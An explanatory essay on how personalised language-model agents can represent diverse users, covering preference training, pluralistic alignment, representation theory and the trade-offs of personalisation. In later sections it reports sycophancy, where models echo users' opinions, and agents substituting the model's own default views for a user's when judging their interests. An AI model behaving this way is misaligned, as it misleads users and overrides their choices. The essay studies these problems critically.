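# Representing diverse users in personalised language model agents

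## What a personalised agent is and how people's preferences enter it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model agent connects the model to tools such as a web browser, calendar, email account or file store so that it can act, and the model chooses each step until the task is done. A personalised agent adapts to one user through instructions, memory or a profile, and may act for that user.

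*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses notation to distinguish personalised agents from ordinary ones. An ordinary agent follows a policy π(a | s, h). It selects an action a given s, the state of its surroundings (the request, a web page, the output of a tool), and h, the context it has accumulated so far. A personalised agent follows π(a | s, h, p), where p stands for the user's preferences, so the same request can have different outcomes for two people. The system has to estimate p from what the user has said and done, and it revises the estimate as the user reacts.

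A poor estimate of a user's preferences does more harm when the system acts than when it only talks. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software bug. A chatbot returns a proposed fix for the user to inspect, whereas an agent edits the files, runs the tests and commits the result under the user's credentials. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people also delegate in short, vague instructions. This leaves the agent wide discretion over how to do the work, so it can pass its developer's evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the task.

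Researchers were asking whose views language models reflect before these agents existed. By 2022 they were giving models survey questions and comparing the answers with those of real respondents. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, two question sets now widely used for such tests, followed in 2023. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked how to design AI systems for people with different values without averaging those values. They proposed that a model might present the range of reasonable views, take on a specified perspective, or match the spread of answers in a population. Later, systems began to act while their users were away. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps, appeared in November 2025. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 first-person posts about using it from twelve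 weeks of early 2026.

Suppose a town consults its 1,000 residents on closing a street to cars. Of the residents, 600 are under 60, and 70% of them (420 people) support the closure. The other 400 are 60 or older, and 30% of them (120) support it. That makes 540 supporters, or 54%. Every resident has a personal assistant that can explain the plan, draft a comment or fill in the consultation form.

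### Where personalisation happens

One of the 120 older supporters is a retired woman with asthma who has given up her car. Her assistant can adapt to her in four places.

The simplest way for her preferences to enter is through her own instructions. She writes in the settings that she has asthma and walks everywhere, and the software gives the model that sentence at the start of each conversation. Xu and colleagues class this as an explicit preference, as opposed to an implicit one that the system infers from behaviour. Explicit preferences carry a lot of information, but users supply few of them, and hardly anyone writes down a view on street closures, for example, before the town asks.

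Stored memory fills some of the gap by keeping notes or whole conversations and bringing them back later. OpenAI lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can use, depending on plan and region, and the software selects what is relevant to a given response. Anthropic describes a similar feature for Claude, which carries context from earlier chats into new conversations and into tasks in Cowork, its agent product. If the assistant selects the woman's old complaint about a bus diversion but leaves out her remarks about exhaust fumes, it will get her view of the street wrong, even though both are stored.

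Profiles and retrieved histories both draw on a larger body of records. A profile condenses the records in advance into a list of attributes or a short description of the person, while a retrieved history comes from searching them for each request. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that new users have little history to search, and that simple search methods match keywords and miss meaning. A search for "street closure", for example, would miss ten messages about asthma.

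Finally, preferences can enter through trained parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A developer can train a small add-on for each user, or a separate scoring model that reflects that user's taste. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this changes a model more deeply, because text in the prompt steers surface behaviour more easily than underlying reasoning. Such training is also expensive, needs a lot of data from each person and, as Ziems and colleagues note, can overfit to a user's past patterns. Instructions, memory and profiles leave the parameters unchanged and instead add to the text that a shared model reads. That model already carries preferences that came from other people.

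### How preference training works

Most of those preferences enter through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as collecting human preferences, training a reward model, and optimising the language model against it.

The process starts with a prompt, for which the model writes two candidate responses, A and B. A human annotator reads both and picks the better one. Many thousands of such choices make up the preference data. From these data the reward model learns to give any response a numerical score r, such that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

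P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then tunes the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution. The tuned model's probability for a response is the original model's probability multiplied by e^(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r is the response's score, and β sets how much the score weighs relative to the penalty.

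The reward r(A) does not depend on who is judging. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that using the formula means assuming every annotator has the same preference between any two responses. Gârbacea gives a case where this is false: 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like answers with careful caveats. The reward model fits the pooled choices by scoring the direct answer about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Without annotators' names, the data and the resulting 0.41 would be the same if every annotator wavered between the two styles and chose the direct answer six times in ten.

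Tuning can then make the majority's share of the answers larger than its share of the annotators. Suppose the original model would give the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the tuned model gives the direct answer 60% of the time. With β at 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 10, 98%, so the 40% who wanted caveats almost never get them. By the same arithmetic, if the town's residents served as annotators and each chose the response that agreed with them about the street, the model would give the response preferred by a 54% majority 83% of the time at β = 10.

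Sorensen and colleagues describe this as fitting the "average" human preference and treating human variation as noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, describes models that partly address this by giving each annotator a rationality parameter, a number for how closely that annotator's choices follow the common ranking. These models still assume one ranking for everyone, so they represent a person who consistently prefers caveats as a careless judge of directness rather than as someone with different tastes.

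Gârbacea also points out that a few thousand annotators supply the judgments, while billions of people use the result. Averaging those judgments loses very little where nearly everyone agrees, for example that an answer should get the date of the consultation right. It loses more where people differ, and the same users lose out repeatedly if they are in the minority on several things at once. Newer methods mostly leave this problem in place. Direct preference optimisation, which Ziems and colleagues count among the main alternatives, needs no separate reward model but learns from the same kind of pooled comparisons. Constitutional AI has a model judge responses by a written list of principles, so whoever writes the list has to settle the disagreements.

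### The default is not neutral

Even without information about its user, a language model can match some groups' judgements more closely than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness on five-point scales, and the paper compared the distribution of each model's ratings with those of annotators from different groups. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to men and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' similarity to White annotators and to Black annotators was 0.089 for base models, which have had no instruction training, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to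 shifting more than a third of a model's ratings by one step on the five-point scale.

This skew exists before anyone collects preferences, and Christian and colleagues found that it can persist through preference training. They discuss two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. A developer's choice of base model therefore affects which values the trained model favours.

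The evidence on politics is less uniform. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models almost always took a side on 24 contested issues, and that the stance stayed stable across different ways of prompting in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports the opposite for one instruction-tuned model, which gave balanced answers to all 84 open-ended prompts. It attributes the left lean in earlier studies to their use of forced-choice questionnaires, which don't allow a balanced answer. That is a fair objection to calling a chatbot partisan based on a questionnaire. It is less reassuring about agents, because an assistant that fills in a yes-or-no consultation form for an absent resident also has to choose a side.

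### One person or a whole population

"Representing users" covers two tasks. One is acting faithfully for a single person, and an agent's fidelity is how closely its statements and choices match that person's own. The other is reflecting a reference population, the defined set of people whose judgments a model's answers are compared with. The model's representativeness is how closely its answers match those judgments, overall and group by group. The retired woman cares about fidelity, while the town council cares about representativeness if it wants to forecast the consultation.

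If all 1,000 assistants reported their residents' views perfectly, the total would be right as well. But the total can be right even if many assistants make mistakes, as long as the mistakes cancel out. Three crude ways of filling in the forms show how much the accuracy of the total can differ from the accuracy of the individual reports.

| How the assistants answer | Residents whose own view is recorded | Support overall | Support under 60 | Support among older residents |
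|---|---|---|---|---|
| True views | 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 30% |
| True answers, shuffled at random within each age group | about 580 | 54% | 70% | 30% |
| "Yes" for everyone under 60, "no" for everyone older | 700 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| "Yes" with a 54% chance, whatever the age | about 503 | about 54% | about 54% | about 54% |

Shuffling gives the council exactly correct figures but misreports about 420 people. Answering by age gets 120 more residents right, but it gives the council a worse forecast because it leaves out every younger opponent and every older supporter. The random rule gets the total right but erases the disagreement between the generations. Because of this kind of failure, *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores agreement at the centre of a distribution separately from the variation within the population.

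Real systems show the same split. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied digital twins, which are models given a long record of one person's answers to predict that person's further responses. The twins represented 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. The study compared people with their twins on 12 behavioural experiments, each with two conditions. In the experiment on framing, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes the answer, the effect was 0.761 standard deviations in humans and 0.941 in the twins, which is fairly close. Yet within the same condition, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003. The twins reproduced the overall effect but predicted almost nothing about who would depart from the average. The experiment on proportion dominance, which tests whether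 people respond more to the share of lives saved than to the number, showed the reverse pattern. It had the highest individual correlation of the twelve, 0.260, but the overall effect had the wrong sign, at −0.040 against 0.224 in humans. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which is by now an old and small model. A second study with newer models found improvements on some measures but no dependable gain in the information the twins could add about individuals.

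Accuracy figures can hide this weakness. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an individual accuracy of 0.748 for twins built from rich personal data, compared with 0.746 for twins built from demographics alone and 0.629 for random answers. Similarly, the assistants that answer by age are right about 70% of residents while using only their dates of birth.

A change that helps a model predict individuals' answers can make its overall distribution of answers less accurate. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 respondents to a US survey had answered two questions about vaccines. Rewriting the prompt from casual sentences into a formal survey record made Claude Sonnet 4.6 agree better with individual respondents about their confidence in federal oversight of vaccine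 safety (up 0.046 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but moved its overall distribution of answers further from the real one. The same rewrite brought the distribution closer for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The setback was small and confined to one model on one question, though it recurred under two other formal wordings. The gain in agreement came from more widely spread predictions, and the average squared error did not fall. A developer who had checked only individual agreement would still have adopted the new prompt.

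## Stating whom an agent represents, and in what sense

Two developers can both claim that their systems represent the town's residents and mean different things. The word "representative" had several meanings long before language models. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word's history and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone".

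In statistics, "representative" first described samples. In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying part of a population instead of counting everyone, and wanted that part to be an "approximate miniature" of the whole. People have endless characteristics, so no sample can match the population in all of them, and somebody has to choose which ones matter. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead. The sample's makeup can differ from the population's if the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly. Some machine learning researchers call a dataset representative when every subgroup has an equal share, so that a model is trained on enough examples of groups that are small in the population.

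The choice between these meanings can change the result of the town's consultation. In a proportionate sample of 100 residents, 60 are under 60 and 40 are older, and support for closing the street averages 54%. In a sample with 50 people from each age group, support averages 50%, a tie, unless the analyst weights the responses back to the town's proportions.

In politics, a representative is someone who speaks for others, and Chasalow and Levy describe a case in which this meaning conflicted with the statistical one, of being typical of a group. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters spoke for their neighbours because they knew more than them. By the 1920s their reports had proved inaccurate, and farmers began to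 report only on their own farms. This created a new problem, because the qualities that made someone a good reporter also made him an atypical farmer. Random sampling eventually solved it, but ended the department's long relationships with its volunteers.

The word "represent" can also give data more authority than they deserve. In the 1930s and 1940s, George Gallup advertised his opinion polls as miniature electorates, although the early polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) draws on media studies to make a more basic objection, that representation is not a fixed quantity that a score can capture, because people dispute what a portrayal of them means. This objection is strong against scoring pictures of a culture but weaker against counting how many residents would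 tick "yes" in a survey, although somebody still chose the question and the possible answers.

### Resembling people and acting for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists four views of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their position and how the people they represent can hold them to account, but it sets no standard for their conduct. The standard for symbolic representation is whether those people accept the representative. Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented, and its standard is how accurate the resemblance is. Substantive representation means acting for them, and its standard is whether the results serve their interests.

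For language models, the most important difference is between resembling people and acting for them. The retired woman with asthma wants the street closed, but 70% of older residents oppose the closure. A model that answers as a typical resident of her age will oppose it too, and so work against her even though it resembles her group. An assistant that resembles nobody in the town can still act for her well if it knows about her asthma and fills in the form accordingly.

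Thomas Fossen makes a similar distinction in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* and points out that German uses *vertreten* for acting on someone's behalf and *darstellen* for portraying something. A portrayal always characterises its subject in some way. A simulation of older residents, for instance, might portray them as opponents of the closure, and the 120 who support it could reasonably object.

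Pitkin defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". By this definition, an assistant that reliably did what was good for the woman but ignored her corrections would not represent her. Pitkin also thought that descriptive representation left no room for accountability. The woman can correct her own assistant or switch it off, but she can't do either to a simulation of people her age.

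Other theorists defend resemblance, at least in some circumstances. Anne Phillips argues that representatives from excluded groups bring up interests that everyone else has overlooked. Jane Mansbridge considers resemblance useful where a group mistrusts outsiders or has not yet worked out what it wants. For example, older residents might raise the distance from the nearest bus stop to the shops, which a survey written by younger people would leave out. But Iris Marion Young warns that one person speaking for a group can silence differences within it.

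Research on language models often treats acting for people as predicting them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) observes that several papers "represent" individuals by predicting their preferences on policies they have not yet considered. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) asks what makes a good representative and trains agents to express particular individuals' preferences.

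Predicting how people would vote and judging what is in their interests can lead to very different votes. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave four language models the biographies of 100 invented American voters. In one condition, the models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. In the other, they estimated how a "yes" and a "no" would affect the voter's welfare in the short and long term, and a formula picked the better option. Predicted support for more immigration averaged 59%. When the formula gave most weight to the long term, support rose to 92%. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

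These figures do not show that the second method served anyone's interests, because the voters were invented and the models estimated the welfare effects. On policies without expert consensus, the second method also moved votes towards each model's default, the position it took when given no voter to consider. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time when it predicted how voters would vote and 83% when it judged their long-term interests. An instruction to serve people's interests may therefore bring in the model's opinions. The models are several generations old, but the choice between the two tasks also applies to newer ones.

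### What to do with disagreement

A developer who wants a model to reflect a population must still decide what the model should do when people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues proposed three answers, each a form of pluralism with a formal condition in which M is the model, x is a question and y is an answer.

**Overton pluralism** requires a model's response to cover all the reasonable answers to a question and nothing else. Formally, M(x) = W(x), where M(x) is the model's response to question x and W(x) is the window, or set of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Suppose that 60 of the older opponents would accept a closure that exempted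 drivers with disabilities. An Overton-pluralistic assistant might set out the arguments for closing the street, for keeping it open and for closing it with exemptions. Whether the third option belongs there depends on how much support a view needs to count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window creates false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has.

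**Steerable pluralism** adds an attribute a, such as a value, a school of thought or a group of people. The model meets the condition if its answer M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. If a is "clean air comes first", the assistant supports the closure. If a is "people with limited mobility must be able to reach the shops by car", it asks for exemptions or opposes the closure. Groups are harder to reflect faithfully than values because their members can disagree. No single answer is faithful to "a resident over 60", since 30% of residents over 60 disagree with the rest.

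A model's answers can also change a lot in response to an attribute without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model answers "yes" 54% of the time when given no information about the resident, and 5% of the time when given that the resident is over 60. If the true figure for residents over 60 is 30%, the answers have moved in the right direction, but the error has grown slightly, from 24 percentage points too high to 25 points too low.

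**Distributional pluralism** requires the model to give each answer as often as a reference population G does, so that P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x). On the street closure, it should answer "yes" in 54% of runs and "no" in 46%, which cannot be checked from a single response. This is useful for a council that wants to try out a survey before sending it to residents, but poorly suited to an adviser, since two neighbours who asked the same question could get opposite recommendations by chance. The model would also reproduce harmful opinions as often as people in the population hold them. Finally, the approach needs a definite population, which a general-purpose chatbot does not have.

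Meeting one condition can mean failing another. An assistant that always gives the same overview of the arguments may be fully Overton-pluralistic, but it never answers "yes" or "no", so it cannot match the town's distribution of answers. Describing a system as "pluralistic" is therefore too vague unless its developer says which form they mean.

### Whose judgments count

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a claim about pluralism should specify both what the model does with disagreement and whose judgments decide whether it has succeeded. They distinguish three kinds of reference: a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup with a shared social or demographic attribute. These are different targets, even when the same survey supplies all three.

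A model's estimate can be correct for the whole population but wrong for its groups. A model that put support at 40% among younger residents and 75% among older ones would still match the town's overall 54%, but it would get the majority view wrong in both groups.

Wu and Bodhwani used the two questions to sort the literature available up to 14 October 2026. They collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics, and included in their matrix the 29 that had both one of the three objectives and a reference group of real people. Some of these works tested more than one combination, so the matrix has 38 entries.

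| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

Three cells of the matrix are empty. The cell for steerable pluralism with a whole population is empty partly because of the coding rules, since work on steering a model towards a general perspective often names no actual population. The two gaps for Overton pluralism are more important. Every study in the matrix that tested whether a model covers the reasonable views used one window for everybody. Yet the 60 older residents who want exemptions make up 6% of the town and 15% of its older residents. If a view needs 10% support to count as reasonable, theirs falls outside the town's window but inside their age group's. Wu and Bodhwani propose a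 benchmark that would ask several well-sampled groups which views they consider defensible. Their counts cover only the works they found, and they did not have a second coder check the classification.

Their categories also leave open who belongs to the population. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, role, authority or obligations the decision materially affects. By that standard, the council should also hear from shopkeepers and delivery drivers who work on the street but live elsewhere. Even a carefully drawn sample of residents would miss them.

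People who respond to a consultation are another population. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations. A single proceeding on internet rules in 2017 drew about 25 million, many of them copies of campaign templates, so the researchers grouped near-identical comments into clusters. They could link about 18% of all comments to a response from the agency, but between 27% and 87% of clusters, depending on the agency. Counting clusters rather than comments gives each argument equal weight, however many people sent it in.

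Spangher and colleagues had language models comment on proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points that human commenters had made. For most models, the feedback agreed most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions, and asking the models to adopt personas did not remove the skew. This is good evidence that the models fail to represent the people who comment on regulations, but weaker evidence about the American public, because most Americans never comment on them.

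### Where a single person fits

Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a related but separate topic and leave individuals out of their matrix. They argue that success with individuals does not imply success with populations, or vice versa, and results from digital twins of 2,058 Americans support this.

The town example supports this argument even if every assistant represents its user perfectly. Suppose that all 600 younger residents have an assistant, but only 100 of the older ones do, and that 30 of those 100 support the closure. The assistants would then report 450 supporters out of 700, or 64%, which is ten percentage points above the true figure. Better personalisation could not correct this error, because the error comes from who has an assistant.

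The definition of steerable pluralism gives less reason to exclude individuals. The condition allows the attribute a to be one person's priorities, and Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as an important application. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, apply the idea to organisations, which also fall outside the three kinds of reference. They test whether models decide cases as the European Court of Human Rights did, using 1,000 of its past decisions as the standard. A person's past choices could also be used as a standard.

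Distributional pluralism is less useful here. If the retired woman firmly supports the closure, matching her distribution means answering "yes" every time. Only someone who wavers has a mix of answers to match, and measuring how often they give each one would require asking them repeatedly.

It is reasonable to leave individuals out of a count of population studies, but personalised agents still have a testable target. A developer can claim steerable pluralism with one named user as the reference and test the claim against that user's own judgments, though the result would not support conclusions about a wider population.

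### From a vague claim to a testable one

"Alignment" and "values" have even less settled meanings than "representative". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed referent that different groups define in their own ways. Researchers have defined it as agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, intentions or goals, or with the preferences that people state, reveal or would hold under ideal conditions. Few people object to alignment in the abstract, but a developer who wants to train or test a model has to decide whom to hire as annotators and what instructions to give them, and those decisions affect whose values the model is trained on or tested against.

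Kirk and colleagues describe two decisions that determine what "alignment" means in practice. The first is whether to ask annotators about something broad, such as which answer is better, or about a specific trait, such as honesty. The second is whether to prescribe a definition or let annotators apply their own. OpenAI took a specific, prescriptive approach when it gave reviewers detailed guidelines on political bias. Ruibo Liu and colleagues asked annotators how far an edited response improved "alignment with human values" without defining "alignment" or "human values". Under a prescriptive approach, disagreement between annotators counts as error, while under a descriptive approach it is part of what the researcher wants to know. Personalisation needs the descriptive approach, because guidelines on the right answer would remove the differences that the assistants are supposed to learn.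 But open instructions do not make the data inclusive. If a few American crowdworkers do the rating, the data will reflect their values, and readers could not tell this from the instructions.

A testable claim needs a construct, a proxy and a metric. The construct is the thing of interest, the proxy is something observable that stands in for it, and the metric turns the comparison into a number. Weller and Barkett specify all three. Their construct is an organisation's decision policy, meaning how much importance it gives to each feature of a case. Nobody can observe this directly, so their proxy is a set of weights estimated by fitting a regression to the organisation's past decisions. They estimate weights for each model in the same way, then compare them with the organisation's. Their metric is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. On the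 court's cases, ten models scored between −0.211 and 0.844. The proxy is imperfect, since the regression predicts the court's decisions only moderately well.

The second study, on historical German credit decisions, shows how much the assessment of a model depends on the metric. Five models all agreed with the recorded decisions about as often as guessing would (44% to 54% of cases, against 50%), but they differed widely in how many applicants they rated as good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 gave that rating to 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini to 68%, so an applicant's chances would depend heavily on which model the bank used. A higher similarity score is also not always better. The historical policy gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers, so a model that matched it closely would reproduce possible discrimination.

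A proxy can also be far removed from the people the construct is about. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), simulated personas read a policy and rate from 1 to 5 how far it represents their perspective. This resembles Pitkin's symbolic standard, which is acceptance by the people represented, except that the ratings come from a model. High ratings would be evidence about real people only if real people with similar backgrounds gave similar ratings.

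The claim "our model represents local residents" does not specify whether the model resembles the residents or acts for them, which residents it means, or what would count as failure. A testable version could read: "When told only a resident's age group, the model supports the street closure as often as residents of that age group do, to within ten percentage points for each group." The objective is distributional pluralism, and the references are two subgroups. The construct is residents' opinion of the closure, the proxy is a yes-or-no answer in a survey, and the metric is the difference between two percentages. The new claim is much narrower, but a survey could prove it wrong.

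Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum that every report of such a test should state:

- **The objective:** which form of pluralism the developer claims.
- **The reference population and sampling frame:** whose judgments count, and the list or procedure that supplied the respondents. A random draw from the register of residents and an open web form reach different people.
- **How people gave their judgments:** the question, the options and the date. Residents who can choose only "yes" or "no" cannot ask for exemptions.
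- **How the model gave its answers:** the prompt and the method. A developer can sample many answers, read off the probability of the first word, or ask the model to estimate a percentage, and the results may differ.
- **The metric:** the measure that tests the claim, whether a distance between distributions, a coverage score or something else.
- **Cell sizes and uncertainty:** how many people stand behind each subgroup figure, and how far chance could have shifted it.

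The last item can determine whether there is a result. Suppose that the council surveys a random 80 of the 400 older residents and finds 30% support, while the model outputs "yes" for that group in 46% of several thousand runs. The gap is 16 points, but with 80 respondents the survey figure has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The true gap could therefore be as small as 7 points, which is within the limit of ten, so the survey doesn't refute the claim. If the council surveyed a random 180 older residents instead and again found 30% support, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. The true gap would then be at least about 11 points, and the claim would fail.

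## Deciding how far an agent should take on its user's values

An agent that faithfully represents the retired woman with asthma could repeat her mistakes along with her priorities. Its developer therefore has to decide which parts of her outlook the agent should adopt, and which parts of its behaviour should stay the same for every user. To do this, the developer has to work out what "her values" are, weigh the reasons for adopting them, and decide what the limits should be and who should set them.

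### What counts as a user's values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind those instructions, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and well informed, their interests, and moral values as an individual or a society defines them.

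Suppose the woman types "get the consultation form out of the way". An agent that followed the literal instruction could submit a blank form, while one that followed her intention would fill in her opinion. But intentions can rest on bad information, and she might mean to oppose the plan because she has misread the map and thinks her bus will no longer stop nearby.

Revealed preferences do not depend on what she says, but many different sets of goals can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. The woman walks to the shops every day, but she might do so because she loves walking, hates cars or wants to save money, and each explanation predicts a different answer on the form. Behaviour also reveals little about situations that people rarely meet, such as emergencies.

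Even when an agent correctly infers what its user wants, that preference may deserve little weight. People want things that harm them, and some want to control how others live. People also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. For example, someone who has lived beside a busy road for forty years may never think to ask for clean air.

Correcting her preferences for missing information would deal with the misread map but not with a wish to hurt someone, which a rational and well-informed person can have. Serving her interests works better here, because the agent would not then help her harm herself. An old argument also supports letting a representative's judgement override a constituent's opinion. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgement and, in a passage that Fulay and colleagues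 quote, "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

Burke's voters could remove him at the next election, but the woman may not notice if her agent replaces her opinion with its default. Fulay and colleagues found this drift towards the default when models judged people's long-term interests. Interests also leave out what people owe each other. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in someone's interest without being right.

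Gabriel prefers principles that let the user direct the system within constraints that protect other people. John Stuart Mill's harm principle has this structure, since it leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A developer who accepts it can have the agent obey the woman in some cases and overrule her in others, but still has to decide when it should do each.

### The case for adapting to the user

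Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) begin their case for personalisation in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* by noting that few people shape a model's default behaviour. Most earlier alignment work used feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines from a handful of developers and researchers. Letting users adapt a model to themselves would give developers and their annotators less control over its behaviour.

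Their example of an imposed outlook is WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions. When asked what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and American customs. A couple planning a different kind of wedding would have to correct it before they got any help. Similarly, an assistant might answer every question about the street closure by discussing traffic and trade, even though the retired woman cares most about exhaust fumes. Starting with the fumes would make the answer more useful to her, even with the same facts.

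The argument from autonomy is that people should control a technology they rely on. Critics reply that recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites, also adapt to their users and often leave them feeling powerless. Kirk and colleagues think the effect depends on who has control. Making explicit choices, such as choosing settings, prompts users to reflect on what they want, while inference from their behaviour does not. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalisation gives people what they would endorse on reflection, especially when it relies on inference. The argument from autonomy is therefore much stronger for a settings page than for an agent that silently infers its user's politics.

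Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a political case for agents that know their users' views in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). Representative democracy exists partly because citizens can't all be in the room, and politicians learn very little from elections about what each citizen wants. An agent could advise its user on how to vote or, much more speculatively, vote on the user's behalf. It would consult the user only when their past statements didn't make their position clear. Ballots could then offer more than "yes" and "no", so the 60 older residents who want exemptions for disabled drivers could say so. Less affluent people vote less often, and an agent could make it easier for them to take part.

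Schneier and Sanders say that last benefit depends on everyone having equal access to such an agent. Access is only part of the problem, because personalisation also takes work. Kirk and colleagues observe that people whose needs differ most from the default have to do the most correcting. A developer who relies on users to fix an unrepresentative default therefore leaves the largest share of this unpaid work to the people it serves worst.

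### The case against

The most direct objection is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the argument by Kirk and colleagues, cites work by Ethan Perez and others in which larger models with more preference training repeated their users' opinions more often. Training on one person's ratings could make this worse. If the woman rates answers higher when they agree with her, a reward model trained on her ratings will score agreement highly, whether or not she is right. She also rates only the answers she sees, so as more of them agree with her, she has fewer chances to show that she would value a good counterargument.

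Across a town, the same process could isolate people from other views. Assistants might give the 540 supporters of the closure only reasons to support it and the 460 opponents only reasons to oppose it. Each group would find the other harder to understand. Much of the evidence Kirk and colleagues cite for this danger comes from social media and recommender systems, so it supports a warning about agents but doesn't measure agents' effect. They also argue that adapting to someone's culture or values does not require hiding alternatives. A user can want both examples from her own life and a balanced account of the arguments.

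Schneier and Sanders raise a problem that would remain even if an agent knew its user's views perfectly. People form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than holding fixed preferences for an agent to discover. The retired woman might change her mind after hearing from a neighbour who cannot walk to the shops, but they won't have that conversation if their assistants exchange forms instead. This is a reason for an assistant to involve its user in a decision, even when it can predict what she will say.

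An agent's loyalty to its user may also harm other people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments at scale. The harm can be less obvious. Ziems and colleagues describe a model that helps doctors take clinical notes and affects patients who never use it. A doctor who likes brief notes might be happy with an assistant that leaves out what the patient considers important, so the doctor's satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

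Finally, an agent has to learn a person's values before it can adopt them, which can lead to profiling. *Personalisation within bounds* criticises a system that built numerical profiles of speakers' values from single remarks. The system took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence, and a parent's remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. Such guesses sort people into categories without their consent. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had a rule against making assumptions about the user. A personalised agent can't follow that rule completely, but it can show users what it has assumed and let them correct it.

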